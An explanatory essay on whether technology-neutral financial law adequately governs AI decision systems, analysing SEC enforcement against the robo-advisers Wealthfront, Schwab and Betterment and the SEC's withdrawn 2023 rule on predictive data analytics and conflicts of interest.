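# Whether technology-neutral law adequately governs AI decision systems

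## What technology-neutral law is and how to judge whether it works

Technology-neutral law regulates an activity, or its effects, in the same way whatever tool people use. For example, a general ban on fraud covers a forged letter, a phone call and a cloned voice alike, even if its drafters had only the letter in mind. Much ordinary law works this way, and Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, pointed out that most inventions don't disturb it: killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device.

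Financial regulators rely heavily on technology-neutral law. Many of their conduct rules, which govern how a firm must treat its customers or behave in a market, are older than any software that could pick an investment or refuse a loan, but regulators still call them neutral. In *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets*, Atkins (2026) described the investor-protection mandate of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as "technology neutral". FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulator, gave its members a similar reminder in its Notice 24-09, and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has declined to write rules specific to AI. Critics doubt that this is enough. In *Navigating the Neural Network*, for example, Hammer (2024) thinks that some uses of generative AI (software that produces new text or other content) may raise problems that no current rule addresses.

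### Three meanings of one phrase

Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "technology-neutral", which Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, found people using in several different senses. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, counted more than four hundred articles that referred to technology-neutral laws, few of which addressed the ambiguity.

In its everyday sense, technology neutrality means equal scope, so a rule applies to a kind of conduct whatever tool is used. *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing* (Linford, 2016) describes this as regulating behaviour rather than technology, and Atkins plainly means the same when he says that misconduct stays misconduct in any medium.

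A legislature can also make a rule technology-neutral by wording it around an effect. In Bennett Moses's example, a legislature could order car manufacturers to fit anti-lock brakes, or it could order that every car stop within a set distance, from a set speed, on a road with a set depth of water. The second rule lets engineers choose how to meet it. American policy favours such "performance standards" wherever they are feasible, according to Maxwell (2015), in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, though small companies may struggle to work out which equipment will comply.

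In telecoms regulation, "technology-neutral" usually means not favoring one competing technology over another. Kamecke and Koerber (2008) describe a principle under which the market, not the state, decides which technologies succeed. They argue that judging whether a regulation is neutral requires an economic analysis of its effects.

A rule can be neutral in one of these ways and not in another. Suppose a regulator required every adviser to meet each new client in person. The rule would have equal scope, because it would cover both human advisers and software, but it would put every automated service out of business. Financial regulators who call their rules neutral are usually claiming only equal scope. That is the easiest of the three to achieve, and it doesn't guarantee that the rules still do their job when software makes the decision.

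### The case for neutral law and the case against it

The main argument for technology-neutral law is that it lasts. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, concluded that legislation should be general enough about technology to last, as long as it still gives people enough legal certainty. Laws tied to a device can become outdated. The US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which at the time meant digital tapes. Copying then moved to the internet, and, as Bennett Moses notes, the Act has provided no compensation for the vast amount of copying there.

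A rule that names a tool is also easy to evade deliberately, because a firm can redesign the tool. If a regulator wrote a rule for programs that rank funds by predicted return, firms could offer the same advice as an unranked shortlist or in a chat. A duty to recommend only what fits the customer would still apply after the redesign. SIFMA's *Request for Comment on Uses, Opportunities, and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a letter to the US Treasury from the leading trade association for brokers and investment banks, adds that regulators who focus on activities and outcomes do not need to define AI. The association's members would bear the cost of any new rules, but it is probably right on this point.

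Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further. He argues that American rulemaking has become so slow that a rule aimed at a fast-moving technology is out of date by the time it arrives, and that the largest companies are likely to have shaped it. He would have lawmakers default to general law and leave judges to apply it case by case. But his model is the common law of property, tort and contract, where an injured person notices the harm and sues. Financial conduct rules depend much more on examiners finding violations, which requires them to know what to look for.

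The usual objection to neutral law is that it is vague, and Bennett Moses explains why by extending the brake example. A stopping-distance rule is neutral between kinds of brake, but it disadvantages an imaginary car that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. To accommodate that car, the legislature would need a more general goal, such as avoiding harmful collisions, and one can imagine vehicles that this wording misses too. The most general version would require everyone to act so as to preserve human life. That law would favour no technology, but it would hardly change how anybody builds a car. She therefore advises drafting at the most general level at which a law still has practical effect.

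Brad Greenberg's *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016) made a broader attack, focused on US copyright law, which protects works in any medium "now known or later developed". Linford, in a reply, groups Greenberg's objections under prediction, penumbra, perspective and pretense. Congress cannot predict the drawbacks of applying an old law to a new technology. A broadly worded law has unclear limits (the penumbra), and they stay unclear for longer because Congress assumes that neutral wording needs no updating. Outcomes then depend heavily on the judge's perspective. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let people download music without paying, yet courts found different grounds for liability, partly because the systems differed in design. The neutrality may also be a pretense, since applying old law to new businesses tends to protect established ones.

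Linford accepts most of this criticism but doubts Greenberg's remedy. Greenberg wanted Congress to list the technologies that copyright covers and an agency to judge whether new ones were equivalent. Linford replies that a list would have many unclear boundaries instead of one. The objection about unclear cases at the edge of a law's coverage applies most directly to finance, because a regulator convinced that its rules already cover AI has less reason to explain how.

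A rule can also fail because of what its drafters took for granted. In *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change*, Favaretto Salvador (2026) reviewed 62 works on obsolete law and concluded that a rule becomes obsolete when changed circumstances falsify its underlying assumptions, making it less likely to do more good than harm. For example, New York requires drivers to keep a hand on the wheel. The drafters assumed that a person would be driving and had no reason to say so. In a car that steers itself, keeping a hand on the wheel may serve no purpose, and an occupant can let go without causing harm. Neutral wording does not prevent this kind of failure, because the assumption never appears in the text.

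Bennett Moses thought neutrality was still possible in the legal system as a whole, with a legislature setting a general goal, an expert agency filling in and revising the detail, and judges interpreting the result in light of its purpose. Finance already has roughly this arrangement. The arrangement is weaker in the United States than when she wrote, because she counted on courts to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024.

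### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish a rule, in the narrow sense, from a standard. A rule fixes its content in advance, so applying it takes only simple findings of fact, such as whether a car exceeded 100 kilometres an hour. A standard names a quality such as reasonableness or good faith and leaves someone to decide afterwards whether the conduct had it. From 1995 to 1998, Montana used a standard for speeding, asking drivers only to keep to a reasonable speed. Dickinson, following the legal economist Louis Kaplow, explains that rules take more work to write because someone must settle their content beforehand, while standards take more work to predict and enforce because their content is settled only once there is a case to decide.

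Technology-neutral law tends to consist of general standards because a drafter who cannot mention the technology has few hard facts left to specify. Some neutral rules are still definite, such as a required stopping distance for vehicles or the American requirement that lenders give reasons for refusing credit. But it is hard to think of an equally definite test for good investment advice, so advisers' duties stay general.

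A legal standard can apply to a new technology for years before firms learn what it requires. Mason and Murphy (2026), two compliance consultants, describe in *Will AI Change FinServ Regulation?* how this happened when brokers began emailing customers. Through the later 1990s, regulators issued occasional notices that the existing record-keeping rules were neutral and still applied. Some firms kept their emails on disaster-recovery tapes, some kept them on the hard drives of personal computers, and some did not keep them. The industry learned what the rules required in practice only after the SEC, the National Association of Securities Dealers and the New York Stock Exchange jointly brought cases and fined several firms in the early 2000s.

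### What the main conduct rules demand

Suitability is the duty to recommend only investments that fit the customer's circumstances, such as age, income, aims and ability to bear a loss. A firm has to learn about the customer and understand the product before it recommends anything.

An investment adviser owes the client a fiduciary duty of care and loyalty. The adviser must give advice that serves the client's interest and either remove its conflicts of interest or disclose them fully.

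The duty of best execution requires a broker to seek the most favourable terms reasonably available for a customer's order. The broker must search diligently but does not have to guarantee the best price on every trade.

Fair lending law in the United States, chiefly the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act, forbids credit discrimination on grounds such as race or sex. A lender that refuses credit must also give the applicant specific reasons, in a statement called an adverse action notice.

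Each duty assumes a particular kind of person. Hammer describes how two of them, the financial adviser and the broker, used to work. The adviser gathered data, met the client to discuss goals and appetite for risk, drew up a plan and stayed in touch. The broker knew the market and the people in it, and matched buyers with sellers by hand or over the phone. Suitability fits an adviser or salesman of this kind, who meets the customer in person and forms a view. Fiduciary duty assumes someone who might feel tempted by a commission and know it. Best execution assumes a broker who could phone one more dealer but sometimes fails to.

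In fair lending, the assumed decision-maker is a loan officer who may have prejudices and could write down his reasons. The doctrine of disparate impact has moved away from that assumption. Where the law recognises the doctrine, a claimant can show discrimination from the unequal results of a neutral practice, without proving intent.

### Three kinds of AI decision system

An AI decision system is software that makes or recommends a decision about a person or a trade. How well it fits the human roles that older laws assume depends on the type of system. A fixed formula consists of instructions that somebody wrote, such as "if the customer is over 65 and dislikes risk, put 30% in shares." It gives the same answer to the same facts every time, and anyone with the code can see why.

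Nobody writes the decision rule inside a learned model. *The AI Revolution* (Maple, Szpruch and colleagues, 2023) describes the most common method, supervised learning. Developers give a program many pairs of inputs and known outcomes, such as past loan applications and whether each borrower repaid. The program fits a function linking the two, which the developers test and then use to predict outcomes for new applicants. A person can read a small decision tree, which splits cases by one question after another, but cannot read a neural network's layers of interconnected calculations in the same way.

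An AI agent chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Some agents are trained by reinforcement learning. Maple and colleagues explain that in this method a program tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and works towards a policy that earns the most reward over time. The method's uses in finance include executing trades and setting prices. Newer agents run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, and can talk with a customer, look up the customer's account and place an order.

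Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on distinguishing prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. The distinction matters because different conduct rules apply at different stages. Suitability rules apply to a recommendation and best execution rules to the handling of an order, while a prediction alone may trigger neither. An employee or another program often stands between a learned model's prediction and the trade, but an agent can go through all four stages with nobody in between.

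### Four tests

A neutral rule can fail at several points, which call for different remedies. Four tests keep them apart.

- Reach: does the rule bind whoever runs the system? This often turns on the regulatory perimeter, the legal line between activities that need a regulator's authorisation and those that do not.
- Breach: does the harm count as a violation?
- Proof: can anyone find the violation and prove it?
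- Sanction: is the consequence large enough to change conduct?

Regulators usually use "neutrality" to mean equal scope, which matters for a law's reach but has little bearing on whether the law works in other respects. To illustrate, suppose a retired 71-year-old woman has $200,000 in savings and lives partly on them. Her broker's app recommends that she put $120,000 into a fund of risky corporate debt. She agrees, the fund drops by 35%, and she loses $42,000.

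Reach is clear. The broker holds a licence and made a recommendation, so the suitability duty binds it whether the advice came from an employee or a program. Reach would be in doubt if she had asked a general-purpose chatbot run by a software company. Breach also looks fairly easy to show, because putting sixty per cent of a pensioner's savings in one risky fund is a poor fit. But the firm may argue that she ticked "growth" on its questionnaire, and a standard leaves room for that argument.

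The case may fail for lack of proof. Risky funds sometimes lose money, so her loss alone proves nothing, and she may never complain. If an examiner does investigate and the app runs on a fixed formula, the examiner can read the line that sent her to the fund and run it again with her answers. If the app runs on a learned model, the firm may have retrained it twice since, and kept the recommendation but not the version or the inputs that produced it. Given the same answers, the current model might recommend a government bond fund instead. If the app is an agent, there may be a transcript, but the reasons it gave her may not be what produced the choice. A pattern would be better evidence, such as 4,000 retired customers steered into the same fund, but only the firm holds the data that would reveal it.

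None of this follows simply from using software. Logs of every input and model version provide a far better record than a salesman's phone call does, and an examiner can test a program on ten thousand hypothetical pensioners, which is impossible with a salesman. Whether the proof exists depends largely on which records the firm had to keep, and a general duty to give suitable advice does not specify them.

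Even if the regulator wins, the penalty may be too small to deter the firm. The fund paid the firm one percentage point a year more than a plain fund would have. On 4,000 customers with $120,000 each, that comes to $4.8 million a year, or $14.4 million over three years. A fine of $1 million would leave the firm well ahead. If violations are so hard to prove that the regulator catches only one such firm in five, the fine would have to exceed $72 million to make the scheme unprofitable on average.

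## Robo-advice at Wealthfront, Schwab and Betterment

A robo-adviser is an online service whose software chooses and manages a customer's investments. The best-known ones run largely on fixed formulas, which an examiner can read and rerun, so they should be the easiest AI decision systems for an old rule to govern. In the United States, their providers are usually registered investment advisers, and the SEC (2017) has told them that the ordinary fiduciary obligations apply. It later penalised three of the largest, Wealthfront in 2018, Charles Schwab in 2022 and Betterment in 2023. All three cases were about what the firm had told its clients about the software, and hardly at all about whether the software gave good advice.

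### From questionnaire to portfolio

The customer begins with a questionnaire. SEC staff guidance from February 2017, reprinted in Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017), describes how these questionnaires varied. Some asked only for age, income and financial goals, while others also asked about expenses, investment horizon and risk tolerance. Some gave customers no room to explain an answer, and some gave advisers no way to ask a follow-up question.

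A typical service then assigns points to each answer and adds them up. A 45-year-old woman who is saving to retire in twenty years and says she would keep her investments if they fell by a fifth might score 27 out of 40, which the firm labels "moderate growth".

The score selects a portfolio, usually a mix of exchange-traded funds (funds that investors can buy and sell like shares). Many firms derive the mix from modern portfolio theory, which looks for the highest expected return at a given level of risk. In its simplest version, with one fund of shares and one safe asset, the best proportion to hold in shares is

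extra expected return on shares ÷ (risk aversion × variance of shares).

If the firm expects shares to earn 4 percentage points more than the safe asset, with a volatility of 16% (a variance of 0.0256), it would put 65% of a customer's money in shares at a risk aversion of 2.4 and 45% at 3.5. Nobody can observe a customer's risk aversion, so the firm has to infer it from the score, using a method it chooses itself.

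Markets soon push the portfolio away from its target. If the woman starts with $65,000 in shares and $35,000 in bonds, and shares rise by 20%, they make up 69% of her account. Once the gap passes a threshold, the software sells $4,550 of shares and buys bonds to return her to 65%. Paul's *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* classifies this rebalancing as simple rule-based software.

Some services add tax-loss harvesting. The software sells a fund that has lost value, so that the customer can set the loss against taxable gains, and buys a similar fund to keep the portfolio much the same. The American wash-sale rule disallows the loss if the customer buys the same or a "substantially identical" security within 30 days of the sale.

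### What suitability and fiduciary duty require

Suitability developed as a duty of brokers. FINRA's rule requires a broker to know the product and the customer, and forbids it to recommend a series of trades that is excessive taken together. Since 2020, the SEC's stricter Regulation Best Interest has largely replaced FINRA's rule for retail customers.

Section 206 of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 prohibits advisers from defrauding clients. It does not use the word "fiduciary", but in 1963 the Supreme Court read the Act as resting on a fiduciary relationship between adviser and client. The adviser's duty of care goes beyond giving suitable advice. The adviser must also seek best execution when it chooses the broker, and monitor the client's account for as long as the relationship calls for it. The duty of loyalty requires the adviser to disclose conflicts of interest fully enough for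 the client to give informed consent.

For a robo-adviser, suitability applies mainly to the questionnaire and to how the software turns the client's score into a portfolio. The duty of care continues afterwards, because the client's answers go out of date and the software keeps trading. The duty of loyalty matters most for the choice of funds and the cash the software leaves uninvested, since the firm may earn money on both.

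Section 206(2) of the Investment Advisers Act suits software in one way its drafters cannot have planned. The SEC has to prove only simple negligence, not intent, so the section can cover unintentional coding errors.

### Guidance in 2017, examinations in 2021

In 2017, SEC staff issued guidance on how robo-advisers might meet their existing duties, without creating new ones. The staff suggested disclosing that an algorithm manages the account, explaining its assumptions and limits, flagging contradictory answers from clients, and warning clients who pick portfolios at odds with their stated goals. They also suggested testing code before and after release, and telling clients about changes to it that might materially affect their portfolios.

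In November 2021 the SEC's examiners published findings from their examinations of robo-advisers. Nearly all the firms received a deficiency letter, according to the law firm Dechert's *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding Electronic Investment Advice* (2021). Some client questionnaires relied on only a few data points. Many advisers did not test whether their platform's advice matched clients' objectives, and some had no written procedure for checking that the algorithms worked as intended. More than half had contract terms excusing them from liability in ways that could conflict with their fiduciary duty.

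Those findings concern the advice itself. But in a deficiency letter, examiners ask a firm to correct the problems and impose no fine. The letter is private, so the firm's clients do not normally learn of it. The examiners found no deficiencies in portfolio management at firms with adequate compliance programmes, some of which tested their algorithms at least quarterly.

### Wealthfront and the wash sales

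Wealthfront, a California firm, managed more than $11 billion when the SEC brought what it described as its first enforcement actions against robo-advisers. From October 2012 to May 2016, Wealthfront told clients in its paper on tax-loss harvesting that it monitored all their accounts to avoid any trade that might trigger a wash sale. It had not programmed its software to do that. The software could sell a fund to harvest a loss, and then a rebalancing trade or the client's own instruction could buy the same fund back within the 30-day wash-sale window.

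In its 2018 order *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC*, the SEC found that at least 31% of the accounts in the tax-loss harvesting programme had some wash sales. The harm was much smaller than that figure suggests, because wash sales made up about 2.3% of the losses harvested from 2014 to 2016. On $5,000 of harvested losses, that is $115, which would push about $35 of tax savings into a later year for someone taxed at 30%.

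The SEC charged Wealthfront under section 206(2), along with section 206(4) and its rules on advertising and compliance procedures. Some of the charges had little to do with software. Wealthfront had retweeted praise from its own employees and investors without mentioning their interest, and had paid bloggers about $97,000 for client referrals without the required disclosures. The firm settled for $250,000 without admitting or denying the findings. The order does not record who first noticed the mismatch between what the paper said and what the program did, but finding it required no judgment about investments.

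### Schwab and the idle cash

Schwab charged no advisory fee for its robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, but it required clients to hold pre-set amounts of cash, as Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Brings Robo-Adviser Case Against Charles Schwab for Misleading Clients* (2022) explains. The software followed that instruction. Schwab moved the cash to its affiliated bank, which lent it out at a higher interest rate than it paid the clients.

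A client with 12.5% of a $100,000 account in cash has $12,500 uninvested. If investments return 6% a year and cash pays 0.5%, that money earns $62.50 instead of $750. She gives up about $690 a year, more than twice what an openly charged fee of 0.25% would cost her. Over twenty years at those rates, her account ends up about $39,000 smaller than a fully invested one. These figures somewhat overstate the loss, because cash also makes a portfolio steadier. A cautious client might otherwise have held short-term bonds, and if those paid 3%, her loss would be about $310 a year.

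From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab attributed the amount of cash in its robo-adviser accounts to a "disciplined" method of building portfolios in its regulatory filings. The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients About Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) describes internal Schwab analyses showing that this allocation would make clients less money under most market conditions. Clients could see the cash in their accounts, but not why it was there or what Schwab expected it to cost them.

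As before, the SEC relied on the Act's antifraud provisions, and the violation was in filings and advertisements. Schwab agreed to pay $186.5 million to affected clients, which LexBlog breaks down into almost $46 million of surrendered gains, more than $5 million of interest and a $135 million penalty. Schwab also had to hire an independent consultant to review its compliance policies, but it did not have to reduce the cash in its portfolios. In *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC*, the company said that the service had performed strongly in line with each portfolio's "risk profile and asset allocation", but this does not address the complaint about the allocation itself.

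Some clients challenged the allocation in a California class action, alleging that the service breached Schwab's fiduciary duty. A federal judge dismissed the case on 7 June 2022, six days before the SEC's order (ThinkAdvisor, 2022). The Supreme Court held in 1979 that clients cannot sue for damages under section 206, so they must rely on state law or on the SEC deciding to act.

### Betterment and the missed scans

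Of the three cases, Betterment's comes closest to a finding that the software itself served clients badly. Its tax-loss harvesting program scanned accounts for losses every trading day until January 2016, when limits on trading volume led the firm to scan each account every other day. If a fund dipped on Tuesday and recovered on Wednesday, an account scanned on Wednesday but not Tuesday would miss the loss. Betterment did not analyse what the change would cost clients or tell them about it, and some of its marketing continued to promise daily scans until 2019.

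To avoid wash sales, the program also restricted tax-loss harvesting when a client combined Betterment's portfolio with another manager's, but the firm did not disclose this. Two coding errors turned the service off for customers who had turned it on. The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) put the total loss at about $4 million in potential tax benefits. Dividing its figures by the number of accounts shows that the loss fell unevenly.

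| Problem | Accounts that lost out | Lost tax benefits | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning every other day | about 25,000 | $1.9 million | $76 |
| Undisclosed limit on mixed portfolios | at least 3,200 | $1 million | $310 |
| Coding errors | at least 700 | $1.1 million | $1,570 |

A client's inquiry in June 2018 exposed a coding error at Betterment that had been running since November 2015, and an outside adviser's inquiry in January 2019 exposed another that was nearly three years old. Betterment fixed both. It told nobody else about the first because it had wrongly concluded that the error had done no harm. After learning of the second, it emailed clients that they might have missed some tax-loss harvests in 2018, although it knew that the error went back to 2016.

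Betterment adopted a policy on algorithms in July 2017 that required compliance staff to check whether software changes made existing disclosures wrong. The wrong disclosures still stayed up for almost two more years, partly because the firm had no adequate procedure requiring engineers and compliance staff to communicate. In July 2018 it changed its client contract to say that it did not guarantee how often it would harvest tax losses, without notifying existing clients.

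The SEC charged Betterment with misleading statements under section 206(2), weak compliance procedures under section 206(4) and missing records under section 204. It also found that Betterment breached its fiduciary duty by changing the contract without notice. Betterment paid $9 million for distribution to the affected clients. ThinkAdvisor's *Betterment to Pay $9M SEC Fine for Tax Loss Harvesting Misstatements* (2023) reported an expected median payout of under $100.

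### Why the advice itself went unjudged

None of the three orders contains a finding that a portfolio was unsuitable for the client who held it. Even the coding errors matter in the Betterment order mainly because the firm did not disclose them and had no procedure to catch them. If Betterment had announced in 2016 that it would scan accounts every other day, most of the scanning case would have disappeared, but clients would have lost the same tax benefits.

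The SEC can prove that a statement is misleading by comparing it with the code, but to prove that advice is unsuitable it needs some idea of what suitable advice would have been, and the industry has no agreed answer. Tertilt and Scholz (2018) examined how robo-advisers in three countries measure risk preferences and found that they ask fewer risk questions than traditional advisers do. They also found that some services ask questions whose answers have no effect on the risk assessment, according to a summary by the CFA Institute (2019), the professional body for investment analysts, which cautions that the data were limited.

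Larger comparisons have found the same lack of agreement. The algorithms of 53 platforms in the United States and Germany distinguish cautious investors from bold ones, but they recommend substantially different portfolios to investors of the same type. Two factors unrelated to the client, the platform's location and its expertise in a particular kind of asset, help explain the differences.

The scores also depend on how the questions are presented. Hongjun Yan and colleagues, in *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market* (2026), surveyed experienced American investors using risk questions common among robo-advisers, and found that the order of the listed choices significantly changed the answers. In the formula above, a change in the score directly changes the proportion held in shares. A firm could therefore move thousands of clients into riskier funds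 by reversing the order of the choices, and each client's file would still show a portfolio that matched her answers.

### Whether software can be a fiduciary

Some lawyers doubted from the start that a robo-adviser could meet an adviser's duty. Fein's *Roboadvisers A Closer Look*, written when only about a dozen such services had many customers, argued that they do not necessarily act in the customer's best interest, are not free of conflicts and fall short of the fiduciary standard of care. The examiners' 2021 findings support parts of her description, particularly on thin questionnaires and contract terms that disclaim responsibility.

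Megan Ji's *Are Robots Good Fiduciaries?* (Columbia Law Review, 2017) replied to this line of argument. Ji denied that automated advice is inherently too careless to satisfy the Advisers Act, and argued that regulators should worry more about loyalty, because a firm can program its own conflicts of interest into the algorithm. The Schwab case five years later fits her account well, since the people who set the software's cash allocation worked for a company with an interest in the bank's lending margin.

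Her argument also makes clear that the fiduciary is the firm, not the software, so the question is whether the firm can carry out its duty through a program. *Regulating Robo Advice Across the Financial Services Industry*, by Baker and Dellaert (2018), starts from the same point. Because people design these systems, regulators cannot simply assume that the advice is honest and competent, and one bad design affects every customer at once. But checking a program also costs less per customer as its customer base grows, since one examination covers them all. Baker and Dellaert concluded that regulators should build the technical capacity to examine these programs.

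The law firm Dechert is more sympathetic to the industry. It argues that a framework built around human trustworthiness does not transfer easily to algorithms, and that regulators have tended to see the consistency of automated advice as a failure to treat clients individually.

Human advisers do not tailor advice very closely to individual clients either. Foerster, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2017), in *Retail Financial Advice*, studied Canadian households and found that the identity of the adviser explained considerably more of the variation in clients' portfolio risk than the clients' own risk tolerance, age and investment horizon did. An adviser's personal portfolio strongly predicted what the clients held. The advice cost about 2.5% of assets a year. These advisers did badly on the measure that Fein and the examiners use against robo-advisers, which is whether the advice reflects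 the client, although regulators had supervised their profession for decades.

This weakens the argument that software is unfit to advise. But it offers little support for the argument that the existing rules work, because it suggests that the duty to give individual advice was never strictly enforced against anyone.

### The four tests

All the firms were registered advisers, and nobody argued that using software took them outside the Investment Advisers Act. The Act's fiduciary duty depends on the firm giving advice, however, so a trading app that only nudges its users towards certain trades can fall outside it.

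A firm violates the law if it describes its software falsely, even through carelessness. Providing a poor portfolio that it described honestly might also be a violation in principle, but the SEC has not shown in any of these orders how poor the portfolio would have to be.

The cases give mixed evidence on whether automated advice makes violations easier to prove. Fixed formulas let the SEC count the affected accounts and estimate the losses, which it could hardly have done for 25,000 conversations with human advisers. But Betterment's coding errors continued for more than two years until customers asked questions, and a customer who lost $76 would have had no reason to ask. When SEC staff asked which clients had turned on tax-loss harvesting, the firm had no accurate records for March 2016 to October 2017.

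The sanctions differed greatly in size. If Wealthfront earned 0.25% a year on the $11 billion it managed, its fine, which went to the Treasury, came to a little over three days' revenue. At the same rate, Betterment's $9 million was about 39 days' revenue on $33.8 billion, and more than twice what its clients had lost. Schwab paid about four times the gains it had to surrender, so on those figures concealment would have been profitable only for a firm that expected to be caught less than one time in four. The sum was still small compared with the business, which had almost $64 billion in assets according to InvestmentNews' *Schwab’s $200 million charge points toward conflicts with cash spreads* (2021). Schwab could also go on holding clients' money in cash as long as it told them why.

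## The US securities regulator's withdrawn rule on predictive analytics

Wealthfront, Schwab and Betterment were investment advisers, so they owed their clients a fiduciary duty whatever their software did. A broker that only takes orders owes much less, because a broker's strictest duties to retail customers begin when it recommends something. A trading app can influence what people buy without recommending anything. In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that would have covered such apps, along with nearly all the other software that brokers and advisers use with investors. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

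### The recommendation trigger

Regulation Best Interest requires a broker to act in a retail customer's best interest when it recommends a security, an investment strategy or a type of account. The broker must take reasonable care over the recommendation, identify its conflicts of interest, and disclose, mitigate or eliminate them. When brokers make no recommendation, they have only more general duties, such as the ban on fraud and FINRA's requirement that communications be fair and balanced.

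The SEC has never defined "recommendation" precisely. It considers whether a customer could reasonably see a message as a call to action, whether the message would influence her to trade a particular security, and how closely the broker tailored it to her. These factors work well enough for a salesman on the phone, but they are much harder to apply to trading app features such as streaks, badges, leaderboards, lists of popular shares, push notifications and celebrations after a trade.

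These features change how people trade. In 2022 the Ontario Securities Commission ran a randomised experiment on a simulated trading app. Participants who earned points of negligible value for trading made 39% more trades than the control group. Those who saw a list of the most-traded shares made 14% more trades in the shares on it. The effect may be larger or smaller with real money, but the list influenced participants without any advice to buy.

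### What the SEC proposed

The SEC (2023), then chaired by Gary Gensler, announced the proposal on 26 July 2023. Commissioners voted three to two in favor, according to an alert on JD Supra, a site for law firm commentary. The two Republicans opposed it.

Three definitions in the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) set the scope of the rule. "Covered technology" meant any algorithm, model or similar method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes". An "investor interaction" was almost any communication with an investor, including managing an account, providing information or soliciting business, but not purely clerical contact. A "conflict of interest" existed whenever the technology took into consideration an interest of the firm or its staff, even if the investor lost nothing.

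The rule would have required a firm to test each covered technology for conflicts before using or materially changing it, and periodically after that. If a conflict put the firm's interests ahead of investors', the firm would have had to eliminate it or neutralise its effect promptly, and disclosing it to investors would not have been enough. The only conflict the SEC exempted was a firm's wish to open a new account.

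The firm would also have had to list its covered technologies and record the date of every material change, the methods and results of its tests, and each time anyone altered, overrode or disabled a technology. Brokers would have had to keep these records for six years.

### One notification under both rules

Suppose a broker's app charges no commission, and the broker earns money from the trading firms that execute its customers' orders. It earns $0.20 on a typical share order and $2 on a typical order for options, which are contracts that can easily expire worthless. Each morning, a machine-learning model picks the notification with the highest expected revenue for each customer, calculated as the chance that the customer trades multiplied by what the broker would earn from the trade.

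One customer is 28 and has $6,000 in an index fund. News about her fund has a 4% chance of leading to a trade, so it is worth 0.8 cents to the firm. A message that trading in a chipmaker's options is unusually heavy today has only a 1% chance but is worth 2 cents. The model therefore sends her the options message, though no employee decided to push options on her.

Nearly all of the firm's duties under Regulation Best Interest depend on whether that message is a recommendation. The SEC could argue that it is, because it names options on one company and the model picked it for her. The firm would reply that the message reports a fact without urging her to act, and that thousands of other people received the same words. If the firm is right, the regulation doesn't require it to consider whether options suit her or to address its conflict of interest, although FINRA's rules would still require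 it to approve her account for options trading.

Courts have not settled whether a trading app's features can count as recommendations. Massachusetts brought a case against Robinhood in December 2020 over its notifications, its lists of popular shares and the confetti it showed after trades, relying on a state rule stricter than the SEC's. Robinhood settled in January 2024 for $7.5 million, a sum that also covered a data breach, before anyone ruled on the question.

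The proposed rule would have covered a firm whose model counts the firm's revenue when choosing which notifications to send customers. The model would be a "covered technology" because it predicts and guides investment behaviour, the notification would be an "investor interaction" because it gives an investor information, and the use of revenue in the formula would be a "conflict of interest". The firm would then have had to determine the effect of that conflict. It could send 50,000 customers the model's choice for a month, and send another 50,000 whichever message was most likely to interest them. If the first group placed 1,500 options orders and the second 600, the revenue weighting caused about 900 extra orders and earned the firm about $1,800. If customers lost an average of $60 on each of those orders, they lost $54,000 in total. In that case, the firm would have had to take revenue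 out of the formula or otherwise cancel its effect.

App companies already run experiments of this kind, known as A/B tests, to improve their products. The SEC gave this as one reason for proposing to require more than disclosure, since a firm that can measure the effects of a conflict of interest can also neutralise them.

### Testing the arguments

The industry's first argument was that existing rules suffice. For investment advisers, that is largely right. A year earlier, the SEC had needed no new rule to bring the Schwab case over idle cash, which involved a conflict of interest built into software. The SEC also accepted that existing duties apply when a firm uses predictive technology to give advice or make recommendations. Existing rules are not enough, however, for brokers who steer customers without recommending anything. The SEC considered an alternative limited to those interactions,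 which would have filled the gap and been much harder to attack.

Firms also complained, correctly, that the definitions covered ordinary software. If an adviser's spreadsheet projects a client's savings after deducting the adviser's fee, it forecasts an investment outcome and arguably takes the firm's interest into consideration. The adviser would have had to test it and document the test. The SEC counted even lookup tables among the technologies that concerned it. For advisers, "investor" also included anyone considering investing in a private fund, so the rule would have covered the model a hedge fund uses in its pitch to a pension scheme.

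The SEC wanted the rule to outlast today's AI, so it defined the technology it covered by what the software does. That made the rule broad, because a great deal of software makes forecasts. Bennett Moses's braking example has the same problem, since more general wording covers more things that nobody was worried about.

The question of disclosure is more evenly balanced. The traditional approach relies on disclosing conflicts, and Dechert's *SEC Proposes New Regulatory Framework for Use of AI* noted that the proposal would shift the focus to eliminating or neutralising them. The SEC reasoned that disclosure about these technologies might have to be long, highly technical and constantly changing. That isn't quite convincing, because a firm can disclose a conflict briefly and clearly without explaining the model, for example by writing "We earn more when you trade options, and we use that to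 choose your notifications." But the customer would probably read this once, when she opened her account, and it would not tell her whether to ignore the message about the chipmaker.

The SEC worried that a model biased towards a firm's most profitable products could send conflicted advice through a chatbot, notifications and a robo-adviser at once. It could, but the firm can also correct the model everywhere at once, which it can't do with a thousand salesmen on commission.

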